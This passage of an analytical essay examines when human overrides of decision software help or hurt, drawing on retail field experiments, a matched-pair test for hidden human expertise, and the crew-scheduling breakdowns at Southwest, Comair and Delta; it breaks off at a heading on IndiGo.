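Overrides are easier to study in retail, where staff make thousands of similar decisions and sales figures soon follow. For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose software flagged products that particular stores should stop stocking. Merchants, the staff responsible for the product range, could keep them anyway. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and let the merchant decide in the rest.

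The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain found the opposite on average. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the sales forecast that goes into an inventory algorithm. Profits were 4.92% higher than when the algorithm ran without their changes.

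The *Web Appendix* to that paper shows that, across the experiment's 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the 20% of products with the highest total margins accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On some of the less profitable products, the merchants' changes reduced profits. The merchants' forecasts were far more accurate than the algorithm's for growing products, with an average squared error of 2.35 compared with 5.98, but only slightly more accurate for established products, at 2.25 compared with 2.26.

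Both experiments suggest that people help most when the software has little history to learn from. At an airline, that might mean a new route or a new kind of disruption.

The two results also suggest that it may be safer to correct the software's inputs than to change its plan. If a controller enters a later ready time for an aircraft, the software replans all the flights, but a controller who takes the aircraft off its next leg by hand has to find the other changes alone. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly, though, and the merchants were making different decisions in each, so the results may differ for other reasons.

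Staff may also accept a plan more readily if it uses their information. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment with a vending machine business. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice, but were more willing once it included their own forecasts.

### When good information makes a forecast worse

It may seem that a person with extra information must improve a forecast by adjusting it. Kesavan and colleagues show why this is not so. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the software's forecast, and $\eta$ the amount by which a person changes it. Leaving aside any constant bias, the spread of errors after the change is

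$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon+\eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

The term $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the spread of the software's own errors. The person's adjustments add a spread of $\sigma_\eta^2$, because some of them are guesswork. The last term is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjusted forecasts are better only if this effect is large enough:

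$$\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$$

In the second retail experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the spread. The covariance was −2,065, which counts twice and so took away 4,130. Overall, the merchants reduced the spread by about 1,770. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants would still have had real information, but their adjustments would have made the forecasts slightly worse.

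The same condition applies to a controller who adjusts repair times. If the adjustments are typically as large as the software's errors, their correlation with those errors must be below −0.5. If they are half as large, the correlation only has to be below −0.25. A controller with only a weak hint about the software's error should therefore make a small correction.

Many people do not vary their corrections in this way. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they knew something it lacked. This increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

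Suppose the software predicts that two repairs will take four hours each. The controller has no special information about the first and would guess six hours. For the second, a mechanic has told the controller that a part is missing, so ten hours looks realistic. A controller who always averages their own estimate with the software's will expect five hours for the first repair and seven for the second. If the repairs take four and ten hours, the controller has moved too far from the software on the first and not far enough on the second.

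Showing participants which information the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though they could not see how it worked. Errors fell by 34% in a further experiment that steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. For a controller, the equivalent would be to start from the software's four hours and change that figure only because of the missing part.

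A controller can't average two plans in the same way, because no option lies halfway between flying a leg and cancelling it. But a controller could make a similar mistake over a whole shift by overriding about one plan in five, whether or not there is news from the hangar.

Overconfidence is another possible cause of bad overrides. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people give too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimate the accuracy of their own information and less because they distrust the AI. The best policy in their study automated cases when the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. An airline would find it hard to copy this policy with a recovery optimizer that treats every ready time as certain.

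Agreement between a controller and the software can also mislead. If both rely on the same database entry, their agreement shouldn't make the controller more confident. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

Some errors in human judgment come from inconsistency. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled how each salesperson at an aluminium retailer set prices, then showed the model's recommendations to that salesperson during real sales. Profits on those quotes were 11% higher than in the control group, although the models lacked information that the salespeople had. The salespeople apparently did better when reminded of how they usually set prices.

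It may also be possible to block only the bad overrides. At Zalando, an online retailer where algorithms set most prices, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested a system that blocked managers' price changes when it predicted the changes would do badly. Profits rose on average, but results were mixed across products.

The mistakes these people made make it unwise to assume that controllers' overrides are usually right. But none of these people were repairing an airline schedule, so an airline would have to test its own controllers' overrides.

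### The matched-pair test

An airline could start by comparing its controllers' forecasts with the software's, but the more accurate forecaster may still lack something that the other one has. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test for whether an expert's forecasts contain any information that is not in the recorded data. It works as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
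2. Add up the errors in the expert's forecasts.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two forecasts, then add up the errors again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled forecasts do at least as well as the real ones.

An expert who uses only the recorded data cannot tell the two cases in a pair apart. Which case gets which forecast is then a matter of chance, so swapping the forecasts should reduce the errors as often as it increases them. If swapping nearly always increases the errors, the expert must be using information that is not in the recorded data.

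In an invented example, a controller forecasts how long 12 repairs will take. The repairs form six pairs, and the two repairs in each pair share an aircraft type, fault code and airport. The software makes the same forecast for both because it has the same data on them. Times are in hours, and the last two columns add up the squared errors for each pair.

| Pair | Actual times | Software's forecast | Controller's forecasts | Controller's error | Error after swap |
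| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 and 5 | 4 | 4 and 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | 5 | 5 and 8 | 5 | 29 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 and 5 | 13 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 and 3 | 3 | 5 and 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 and 6 | 4 | 4 and 7 | 5 | 29 |
| 6 | 3 and 5 | 4 | 4 and 7 | 5 | 17 |

For the first pair, the controller's errors are two hours and one hour, so the squared errors add up to 4 + 1 = 5. After a swap, the errors are four hours and one hour, and the squared errors add up to 16 + 1 = 17.

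The controller's total is 43. Six pairs can be arranged in 64 ways, and only two have a total of 43 or less: the original and the one that swaps pair 4 alone. A controller who was only guessing within each pair would do this well about 3% of the time, so the controller probably has information missing from the database, such as what the mechanics said on the phone.

Yet the software is more accurate, with a total squared error of 25. The controller's forecasts are too long every time, by an average of an hour and three-quarters. If the airline subtracts this from each of them, the controller's total falls from 43 to 6.25, far below the software's. An airline that looked only at accuracy would ignore the controller and lose the most useful information it had. (A real airline should estimate the correction on one set of repairs and check it on another.)

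Swapping reveals this because it ignores constant bias. If the actual times in a pair are $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the forecasts are $f_1$ and $f_2$, a swap changes the squared error by

$$2(y_1-y_2)(f_1-f_2)$$

This is positive whenever the expert gave the longer forecast to the longer repair. Adding two hours to both forecasts leaves it unchanged.

### What the test found in an emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowels. Doctors can also use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates risk from nine recorded facts, such as blood pressure and pulse.

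The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% turned out to need admission. Their decisions were right 55% of the time. A simple rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and missed hardly any more of the patients who needed admission.

But the physicians also used information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical recorded facts, swapping the physicians' decisions for the two patients increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in two. Chance would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a thousand tries. Alur and colleagues note that a physician might ask, for example, about blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and aren't covered by the score.

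The hospital could combine the score with the physicians' judgment or add some of the missing facts to the score, but the test doesn't show which would work better. It also doesn't prove that physicians should be free to ignore the score, because the same physicians were less accurate overall.

An airline would need many pairs. With only 100 pairs of patients, swapping made outcomes worse in five and better in one, which could easily be luck. The result also depends on which data count as recorded. If an airline matches repairs only on aircraft type and fault code, a controller may seem to have special knowledge that is actually in the maintenance database. A fair test of what people add to an optimizer should match the pairs on everything the optimizer reads.

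Alur and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't account for forecasts that change the outcome. Suppose a controller expects a repair to take eight hours, so they send a second mechanic and the repair takes five. The forecast looks wrong, but only because the controller acted on it.

### Why plans are harder to test than forecasts

Except in such cases, the forecasts don't affect how long a repair takes, so the actual finishing time is enough to check both the controller's forecast and the software's. Plans are harder to compare because the airline can carry out only one and can't see how the other would have turned out. If a controller rejects the software's plan and the evening goes badly, the software's plan might have gone better or even worse.

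Matching similar disruptions doesn't easily solve this. Storms rarely hit the same airports at the same time of day with the same crews and aircraft in place, though two brake repairs at the same airport can be much alike. Even if two storms did match, the controller might have used the software's plan in one storm because it looked good and rejected it in the other because of bad news from the hangar, so the difference in cost would partly reflect that news.

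Random assignment would deal with that problem. Whenever the controller and the software proposed different plans, and both were safe, the airline could toss a coin. But the cost of a disruption varies enormously, so it would take a long time to see a difference. Suppose the software's plans are really €10,000 cheaper on average, and the cost of a disruption typically varies by €100,000 around its mean. By the usual statistical standards, the number needed in each group is about

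$$2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{100{,}000}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}570$$

That is more than 3,100 disruptions, which an airline with one such disagreement a day would need over eight years to collect. By then it would have changed the software several times. The car parts retailer could run its experiment much faster because it had thousands of products and stores. One store's stock also has little effect on another's, whereas one aircraft swap can change the next day's schedule for both groups.

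A cheaper method is to replay each disagreement afterwards in a simulation, using the actual repair times, weather and crew absences. This would catch cases in which the software's plan looked cheap only because it relied on a wrong ready time. If the simulation used the same list of costs as the SWISS comparison, however, it would have the same circularity. It would also still depend on guesses about how crews and ground staff would have responded to the unused plan.

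Airlines can also test part of an override by having the controller record the forecast behind it. Suppose a controller gives an aircraft's next legs to another aircraft and writes, "Repair will run past 18:00." By evening, the airline knows whether that was true. After a few hundred such notes, it could apply the matched-pair test to find out whose doubts about repairs are worth acting on. Controllers would also have to record forecasts when they accepted the software's plan, because otherwise the record would contain only the repairs that had worried them.

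A correct forecast does not prove that the override was right. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele warn that better forecasts need not lead to higher profits. A controller might correctly predict every late repair and still switch aircraft too soon, when waiting would have been cheaper. Notes on overrides also omit the bad plans that a controller accepted without noticing anything wrong.

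## What happened at Southwest in December 2022?

Between 21 and 30 December 2022, Southwest cancelled about 16,700 flights and disrupted travel for some two million passengers. By then, its controllers had been using the Baker, the recovery optimizer that some of them had helped create, for about six years. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, files The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022) under the title "Southwest Airlines Crew Scheduling Solver Degenerates Flight Network". During the worst of the breakdown, people were doing much of the crew scheduling solver's work by hand, although the title implies that the solver was to blame.

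### From the first snow to the restart

On Tuesday 20 December, managers told the pilots' union that Chicago Midway might close and Denver would lose some flights, but that they had ample time to prepare. The union's president, Murray (2023), reported this in his Senate testimony, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. The managers had some reason for confidence, because Southwest had cancelled only about 70 of 26,000 flights over Thanksgiving a month earlier.

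The storm reached Denver on Wednesday evening, with heavy snow and a temperature of −8°F (−22°C). A vice president declared a "state of operational emergency" at the airport because so many ground staff were absent, according to internal memos reported in *Southwest Air's execs overwhelmed by winter storm* (Beene, 2022). De-icing crews worked from open buckets on trucks, and in the strongest gusts their fluid did not reach the aircraft. The president of the ground workers' union told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that they tried to explain this to local managers.

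Southwest then cancelled almost every flight in Denver until Friday morning, and almost every flight at Midway from Thursday midday through Friday. These were its two largest stations, and a quarter of its flight crews started and ended their work there. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, told the Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that crews generally worked in three-day sequences across the country. A crew that could not leave Denver on Thursday therefore also missed its flights on Friday and Saturday, possibly in cities with no snow.

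By Friday 23 December, weather had affected 90% of Southwest's routes. But Watterson expected a much better start to Saturday, because staff had spent the day moving crews into position. That evening, fog stopped flights in San Diego, a fault slowed refuelling in Denver, and parked aircraft filled the gates at Dallas Love Field. Many crews began Christmas Eve in the wrong city or on legally required rest, and Southwest cancelled more flights.

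The weather improved on Christmas Day and other airlines began to recover, but hundreds of Southwest flights had no confirmed crew. That afternoon, executives thought the worst might be over. Chief executive Bob Jordan told The Wall Street Journal that the usual remedy was to keep operating, and things were normally in decent shape by the third or fourth day.

Monday was worse, and that night management decided to cut the schedule for Tuesday through Thursday by about two-thirds, from a holiday peak of about 4,000 daily departures to about 1,500. On Wednesday it asked headquarters staff to volunteer for eight-hour shifts in crew scheduling, according to *Leaked Southwest Airlines Memo Asks HQ Employees to Help* (Huff, 2022). Southwest resumed a nearly normal schedule on Friday 30 December.

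Cancellation totals differ slightly between sources. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) gives 16,900 cancelled flights. The department's *Consent Order* (2023), the legal order behind that announcement, gives nearly the same number for flights "cancelled or significantly delayed", so 16,700 is probably closer for cancellations alone.

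### The Baker planned without crews

The Baker rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. A separate program that staff called SkySolver, a GE product that Southwest had customized, then reassigned pilots and cabin crew. This is the sequential method, and as in the Zurich case, it can produce a plan that suits the aircraft perfectly but has no legal crew.

Murray testified that this happened on 23 December, when the Baker's recovery plan was ineffective because it did not match the crews available. SkySolver also solved the pilots' schedules separately from the cabin crew's, and its answers could contradict the Baker's plan. Watterson defended the Baker on an earnings call in January 2023, telling investors that aircraft movements never presented an unsolvable problem, according to MarketBeat's transcript. That is compatible with Murray's testimony, which was about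 crews.

Southwest normally cancelled flights in batches, well before departure. During the storm, communication between the control centre, the airports and the crew schedulers deteriorated, and the airline began cancelling flights frequently and shortly before departure instead. By Thursday morning the crew schedulers had built plans around Wednesday night's delays. The new cancellations removed flights that those plans relied on, and the schedulers had to start again.

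Timing alone can make a crew solver's plan harmful. For example, if the solver needs 40 minutes to produce a plan and the control centre cancels ten more flights every half hour, the plan is already out of date when it is finished.

| Time | Control centre | Crew solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | Cancels ten flights | Reads the schedule and starts |
| 12:30 | Cancels ten more | Still working on the 12:00 schedule |
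| 12:40 | | Delivers a plan that uses flights cancelled at 12:30, then starts again |
| 13:00 | Cancels ten more | Still working on the 12:40 schedule |
| 13:20 | | Delivers a second plan, which is also out of date |

The solver has no bug, but it will never deliver a current plan. Suppose instead that the control centre announces all of the next two hours' cancellations at noon, and no more until 14:00. The plan that arrives at 12:40 then stays valid for an hour and twenty minutes.

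Real changes come irregularly. If they arrive at random, with an average gap of $m$ minutes, and the solver takes $L$ minutes, the chance that nothing has changed by the time it finishes is

$$e^{-L/m}$$

On a bad day, with a 40-minute solver and a change every 30 minutes on average, the chance that nothing changes before the solver finishes is 26%. On a quiet day, with one change every four hours, it is 85%. A solver twice as fast would raise the bad day's figure to 51%, still well below the quiet day's. The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because a single cancellation usually spoils only part of a plan.

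### The repair that came too late

SkySolver repaired crew members' broken schedules and found crews for flights that lacked them. Neither Murray nor Watterson told the Senate how long it took to run, but Watterson had told investors that it could repair a person's schedule only until that person's next assignment was due to begin. After that, a crew scheduler had to repair it by hand. Until someone did, the program had no correct schedule for that person and could not assign them to a flight.

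This could turn a busy day into a collapse, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose ten crew schedulers can each repair 20 schedules an hour with the software, or two an hour by hand. With the software, the team can repair 200 an hour. If 300 schedules break in one hour, 50% above that limit, and all need repair within the hour, 100 miss the deadline. Repairing those by hand takes the whole team five hours. During that time nobody is using the software and the team works 90% slower, so new cases miss their deadlines too.

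Consistent with this, Southwest trained more than 100 employees from other departments to clear the old cases by hand so that the program could work on future flights again, as Jordan explained in Cranky Flier's *We Really Messed Up Here*. In a message to staff on 26 December, which KENS 5 published in full, Watterson said that the crew schedulers had come close to finishing several times, but a new disruption undid their work each time.

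### Crews knew where they were

Much of the information that crew schedulers lacked was simple. Pilots and cabin crew knew which city they were in, when they had last slept and whether an aircraft was waiting outside, but they generally had to phone the schedulers to tell them. Some posted screenshots showing that they had been on hold for eight hours or more.

Southwest could notify crews of a new assignment automatically, but Jordan believed it could not require them to acknowledge the notice electronically without changing a contract. A spokesperson confirmed that the airline would have to renegotiate scheduling rules in its agreements with the pilots' and cabin crew's unions. Southwest therefore relied on phone calls partly because of its labour agreements, as well as its old technology.

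Meanwhile, pilots reported that crew lists named the wrong people or that the scheduling systems had lost track of someone altogether. Fortune (2023) reproduces a message on a cockpit display that began, "Sched is asking to confirm who is operating this flight." Another message told a crew that the schedulers were too far behind for even colleagues in the same headquarters building to walk over and talk to them.

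Each wrong record also produced more phone calls, which lengthened the queue and left other records uncorrected. The team that booked crews' hotels could not keep up with the short-notice changes either. Some crews had no room, and a crew cannot legally fly the next day without its required rest. Murray estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours at some point during the breakdown, many waiting overnight for a new assignment.

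The airline's database could easily record a crew's location and hours, unlike the mechanic's hunch about a repair. The crews had this information, but too few people were available to answer the phone and type it in.

### Flights that had pilots

According to Murray, almost all of the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer assigned when they were cancelled. He also reports that 1,000 to 2,500 pilots a day were deadheading, or travelling as passengers. One pilot deadheaded for five days without flying a plane, and his last assignment left him in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from his base. In some cases the airline could not assign deadheading pilots to operate the flight they were sitting on.

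The claim about assigned pilots needs some caution because Murray gives no count. He also testified that the crew records were unreliable, so an assigned captain may have been in another city or out of duty hours. Even with both pilots, a flight cannot carry passengers without cabin crew. The union also had a reason to stress the point, because on 23 December a Southwest vice president had written a memo blaming pilots' sick calls and fatigue reports.

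Watterson nevertheless conceded to staff in the 26 December message that the airline had legal crews and available aircraft but its technology could not match them. Jordan acknowledged in the same message that employees could see flights waiting for a crew member when someone nearby might have been able to fill in. Before a volunteer at the gate could take the flight, a crew scheduler had to check that person's hours and find out which later flight would lose a crew member.

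Southwest operated 517 empty flights to move aircraft and crews, many of them between cities whose passenger flights it had cancelled. The union argues, according to KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress*, that these aircraft could have carried passengers. Some probably could have, but a passenger flight, unlike an empty one, needs cabin crew and people to load bags, and Southwest was struggling to arrange both. Even if all 517 had carried passengers, the airline would have avoided only about 3% of its cancellations.

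The decision to cut the schedule is harder to judge. Murray says Southwest cut "with an axe," cancelling whatever it considered uncrewed instead of having dispatch work out which crews were available. The cut separated still more crews from their aircraft and created more deadheading. Watterson points to the result, a full schedule on 30 December with few problems.

Both may be right. A more careful cut would have kept more flights, but it would have required an accurate list of where the crews were, which Southwest did not have. Cancelling two-thirds of the schedule in advance also made changes less frequent, so a crew plan could stay valid long enough to be useful. The stronger criticism is that Southwest made the cut too late. Watterson told the Senate that the weather problem had turned into a crew scheduling problem by 24 December, but management waited two more days for its usual remedy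 to work.

### What each side said afterwards

Southwest Airlines (2023) also published its own review, written with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, and identified poor winter preparation, waves of last-minute cancellations and weak communication between teams as the root causes. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), who were outside the company and its unions, reconstructed the first four days of the disruption from public flight data.

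| Account | Main explanation | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murray | Poor preparation, outdated crew scheduling and years of ignored warnings | His union bargains with Southwest and had to answer the charge that pilots were to blame |
| Watterson | Too little winter resilience, then more crew changes than staff and software could process | He ran the operation and was answering to the Senate |
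| Southwest Airlines | Winter operations, cancellation waves and poor communication | The company was reviewing itself, with a consultancy where Watterson had worked for a dozen years |
| U.S. Department of Transportation | No finding on the cause of the cancellations | It wanted a settlement that compensated passengers quickly |
| Dawson and colleagues | Slow departures at frozen airports, then aircraft shortages elsewhere | No stake in the dispute, but they were demonstrating a new method |

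Management's emphasis shifted away from technology. On Christmas Day, Jordan told employees that the airline was suffering from a lack of tools, and in a message the next day Watterson blamed the technology for failing to match crews with aircraft. By 2 February, Jordan was calling it a misconception that technology had caused the breakdown, as reported in Axios' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan on rebuilding reputation* (2023). A week later, Watterson told senators that the crew software "fell down" but that the root cause was winter readiness, according to the hearing transcript, the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023).

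The later version has some merit, since the crew software would have coped if Denver and Midway had kept running. It is also more convenient for Southwest, whose staff had warned it about the software. The December messages deserve more weight as evidence of how the breakdown happened, because in them managers were explaining to their own employees why crews could not get assignments.

The government's $140 million penalty was 30 times larger than any earlier one for breaking US airline consumer rules, but its findings do not settle the matter. They concern jammed customer phone lines, late notices to more than a million passengers, and slow refunds. The department closed its investigation into whether Southwest had scheduled more flights than it could operate without deciding either way. Southwest denied any violation. It owed $35 million of the penalty in cash and received credits for the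 rest: $72 million for future passenger vouchers and $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given out.

Dawson and colleagues built a model of the busiest airports in Southwest's network and inferred the hidden conditions that best explained the actual departure and arrival times. Departures slowed at Denver, Midway and Dallas, where it was very cold, but not at Las Vegas. Yet Las Vegas, Phoenix and Dallas seem to have started each day with fewer aircraft than the day before. Nearly half of the aircraft bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix passed through Denver or Midway first.

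This suggests that aircraft were a bigger problem than Watterson said. But the inference is based on only four days of the disruption, and the model does not track crews. A flight grounded for lack of pilots could appear in the model as a missing aircraft.

### Other airlines had the same crew tool

Murray testified that other airlines used the same GE product during the storm "without issue". If so, the program's limits cannot be the whole explanation. Southwest's review confirms that the vendor supplies many airlines and says the later upgrade would help them too. The other airlines may therefore have had the same gap in their software but never fallen far enough behind to discover it.

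The comparison has weaknesses. Murray does not name the airlines, and his union had reason to blame Southwest rather than a product. The storm may also have affected the airlines differently. United's Chicago hub is at O'Hare, where the main runways were roughly in line with that day's wind. Cranky Flier points out that Midway's runways were more exposed to crosswinds, and Jordan said that crosswinds had closed Southwest's Chicago operation for a while.

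Southwest's network may have added to the trouble. Most large US airlines send aircraft out from a hub and back, while Southwest's usually fly from city to city. Samuel Engel, an aviation consultant, told The Wall Street Journal that this makes a local problem harder to contain. Jordan and Murray, who rarely agree, both deny that the network was to blame, though both also consider it central to Southwest's business.

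### Overruled, starved or mismanaged

None of these accounts describes a controller or crew scheduler who objected to a software plan and saw the airline carry it out anyway. The closest is the pilots' long-standing complaint that SkySolver gave them senseless assignments. During the storm, it had one pilot fly as a passenger from Baltimore to Manchester, New Hampshire, and back the next day. Pilots followed such instructions against their better judgment. But a pilot isn't responsible for the crew plan and can't see the rest of it, so this is weak evidence that Southwest followed the software over the judgment of someone who knew better.

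When the software could no longer help, Southwest's crew schedulers had full authority over the crew plan but could not use it. They had to check each person's schedule by hand, which the software had been doing for them, and this took too long.

From 24 December onwards, the problem is much better described as software without the information it needed. The Baker was designed to work without crew data, and SkySolver no longer had accurate crew data once the repairs fell behind. Both programs could have been working exactly as their developers intended.

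The starvation resulted largely from managers' choices. In October 2021, storms in Florida had led to more than 2,200 cancellations that cost $75 million, and crew scheduling had struggled then too. *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (The Air Current, 2023) reports that Southwest spent 2022 looking at replacement software but moved too slowly. On 27 December, Southwest's head of crew scheduling wrote to staff that the airline had long known about the limits of its tools. According to Murray, no extra crew schedulers were on call on the day of the storm.

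GE and Southwest had an upgrade that could process old cases ready for daily use on 10 February 2023, just six weeks after the schedule recovered. The breakdown cost Southwest nearly $1.2 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review. Even without knowing that the software couldn't process old cases, managers could have seen that two programs were planning separately and that crews could report their whereabouts only by joining a phone queue. Still, Watterson maintains that the storm revealed the gap in the software, and hindsight makes the problem look easier to spot than it was.

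### What Southwest changed

The software upgrade dealt with the most visible failure. Southwest also addressed something closer to the cause by setting up a team in the control centre to bring crew data into decisions about cancellations. It kept a reserve of employees trained to help the crew schedulers, set thresholds for raising the alarm, and expanded electronic communication with crews. The departments that design the schedule and those that run it now report to the same executive.

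To prepare for the next winter, Southwest bought 200 more engine covers and increased its number of de-icing trucks by 60% (Axios' *Southwest Airlines CEO says they're ready for winter after last December's meltdown*, 2023). CEO Bob Jordan told investors in March 2023 that neither the business model nor the route network needed structural change (Aviation Week's *Southwest Airlines Prepares For Next Winter With New Action Plan*).

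A first test came on 11 January 2023, when an FAA computer failure stopped departures across the country for nearly two hours. Southwest cancelled more than 400 flights and delayed over half of the rest, but was working normally the next day, according to AviationPros' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan Talks about the Holiday Meltdown*. It called in 25 of the newly trained staff but did not need them. The software upgrade was still a month away, so the recovery shows only that the old tools could manage a short disruption that left crews near their planned positions.

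By late 2025, Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its control centre, including optimizers for aircraft and crew recovery. In its *Consent Order* (2025), the U.S. Department of Transportation accepted this spending in place of the last $11 million of the penalty, which reduced Southwest's cash payment to $24 million. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest ranked sixth for punctuality and eighth for completing its flights in 2022. In the first nine months of 2025, it ranked third in both.

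The department attributes the improvement to Southwest's investments, especially those in the control centre. That may be partly true, but Southwest spent over $1 billion on its operations in the same period, and the department made this claim while justifying a waiver. Annual rankings also mostly reflect performance on ordinary days, and Southwest was already doing well on those before the storm. It had completed 99.1% of its flights in the last quarter of 2022 up to that point.

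The ground stop of November 2026 was a harder test, with thousands of crews out of place at once. But the national totals combine all airlines, so we can't tell from them whether Southwest's crew plans held up better this time.

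## Do other airline breakdowns show software overruling people?

Southwest's breakdown may not be typical. Comair in 2004, Delta in 2024 and IndiGo in 2025 also lost control of their crew schedules and cancelled thousands of flights. Crew software stopped working at Comair and fell behind at Delta, while IndiGo's crew schedules left too little room for delay. No account of these breakdowns describes a controller, dispatcher or crew scheduler who objected to a software plan that the airline then carried out. The closest match is an anonymous post on a pilots' forum.

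### Comair's hidden limit

Comair was a regional airline owned by Delta, with about 1,100 flights a day and a hub in Cincinnati. An ice storm hit the city on 22 December 2004. By evening Comair was using only 6 of its 48 gates, and the next morning ramp staff needed 8 to 12 hours to dig each aircraft out by hand. Over three days the airline flew 56%, 17% and then 39% of its schedule.

Comair was starting to recover when TRACK, the program that scheduled crews and checked their hours, shut down at about 10 p.m. on Christmas Eve. *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions* (Mead, 2005), by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, traced the shutdown to a limit in the program's code. TRACK could process 32,000 changes and other crew trip transactions a month. Comair had averaged 25,800 a month that year and had never exceeded 30,000, but the storm added 6,200 changes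 in three days. Neither Comair nor the vendor, SBS International, knew about the limit.

These figures imply that the count was about 25,800 before the storm, so Comair had already used up an average month's transactions with ten days left. Nobody in the control centre could have warned of this, because staff had never heard of a limit and Comair began producing a daily count only after the breakdown.

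Staff could still schedule crews on paper. Mead reports that Comair had scheduled seven flights this way during a four-hour power cut in January 2004. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in a 2007 order, gives the same number for the night of 24 December, so one of them may have the wrong date. Either way, seven flights is very few for an airline with 1,100 a day. Management decided that paper could not support the schedule and cancelled every flight on Christmas Day, to restart from what it called a "clean slate".

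Removing the limit would have taken weeks of programming and testing, so Comair and SBS instead restored the database to 21 December and added back only the trips that crews had flown. Leaving out the cancelled trips cut the count by more than 6,000, and TRACK was running again late on Christmas Day. By then crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. Comair cancelled or delayed 3,900 of its 4,500 flights from 25 to 28 December, and the whole week's disruption affected about 269,000 passengers.

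TRACK dated from 1986, and Comair was already testing a replacement. CIO's *Bound to Fail* reports that a pilots' strike in 2001 and the attacks of 11 September had pushed the project aside.

Comair argued that it could not have foreseen a hidden defect in another company's code. The U.S. Department of Transportation rejected this because an airline that keeps a paper backup has evidently foreseen that its software might fail. The case was about hotel rooms for stranded passengers, and the penalty was only $75,000. But the department also said more broadly that an airline remains responsible for essential software even if a contractor develops and maintains it.

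### Delta's backlog

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers at thousands of organizations. Delta's technicians had to repair and restart each affected system by hand, and the applications then needed time to synchronize. The application that confirms whether flights have enough crew took the longest to synchronize, according to Axios' *Delta says crew scheduling software linked to cancellation headaches* (2024).

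Restarting the computers did not restore Delta's schedule. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, told customers that a crew-tracking tool could not process the unprecedented number of changes caused by the shutdown. As at Southwest, the crew records became out of date. Delta later reported that the backlog in its system for building crews' trips had fallen by 75% in 36 hours.

Other airlines recovered sooner than Delta. Fortune (2024) reported that by late Monday morning, three days after the update, United had cancelled only 17 of that day's flights, and American, Spirit, Frontier and Allegiant were mostly back to normal. Bastian pointed out that Delta's flights were more than 90% full. Full flights explain why stranded passengers could not find seats, but not why flights had no crews.

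Delta's pilots knew where they were but could not tell the airline. In its *Chairman's Letter* (2024), the pilots' union ALPA complained that crews could not contact the company "in any capacity" and offered to send its own scheduling experts. The union's chairman told WSB-TV that pilots also volunteered to fly on their days off.

Delta told deadheading crew members that they could operate the flight they were travelling on if they were qualified and rested. The union warned that this could sometimes break federal duty rules. As at Southwest, somebody first had to check each volunteer's hours, and the people who normally did this were overwhelmed.

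Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Fortune (2024) reported in August that the airline expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews. The filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), also lists a $50 million saving on fuel, which brings the net cost to about $500 million.

The pilots' union had warned about crew tracking seven years earlier. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2017) reported that the union called for more investment in those systems after some 3,500 cancellations in April 2017, when some crew members spent more than six hours on hold. The warning was about the whole system, and a controller can't act on that kind of warning by overriding a particular plan. Only management could have replaced the software or hired more schedulers.

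### IndiGo's crew schedules

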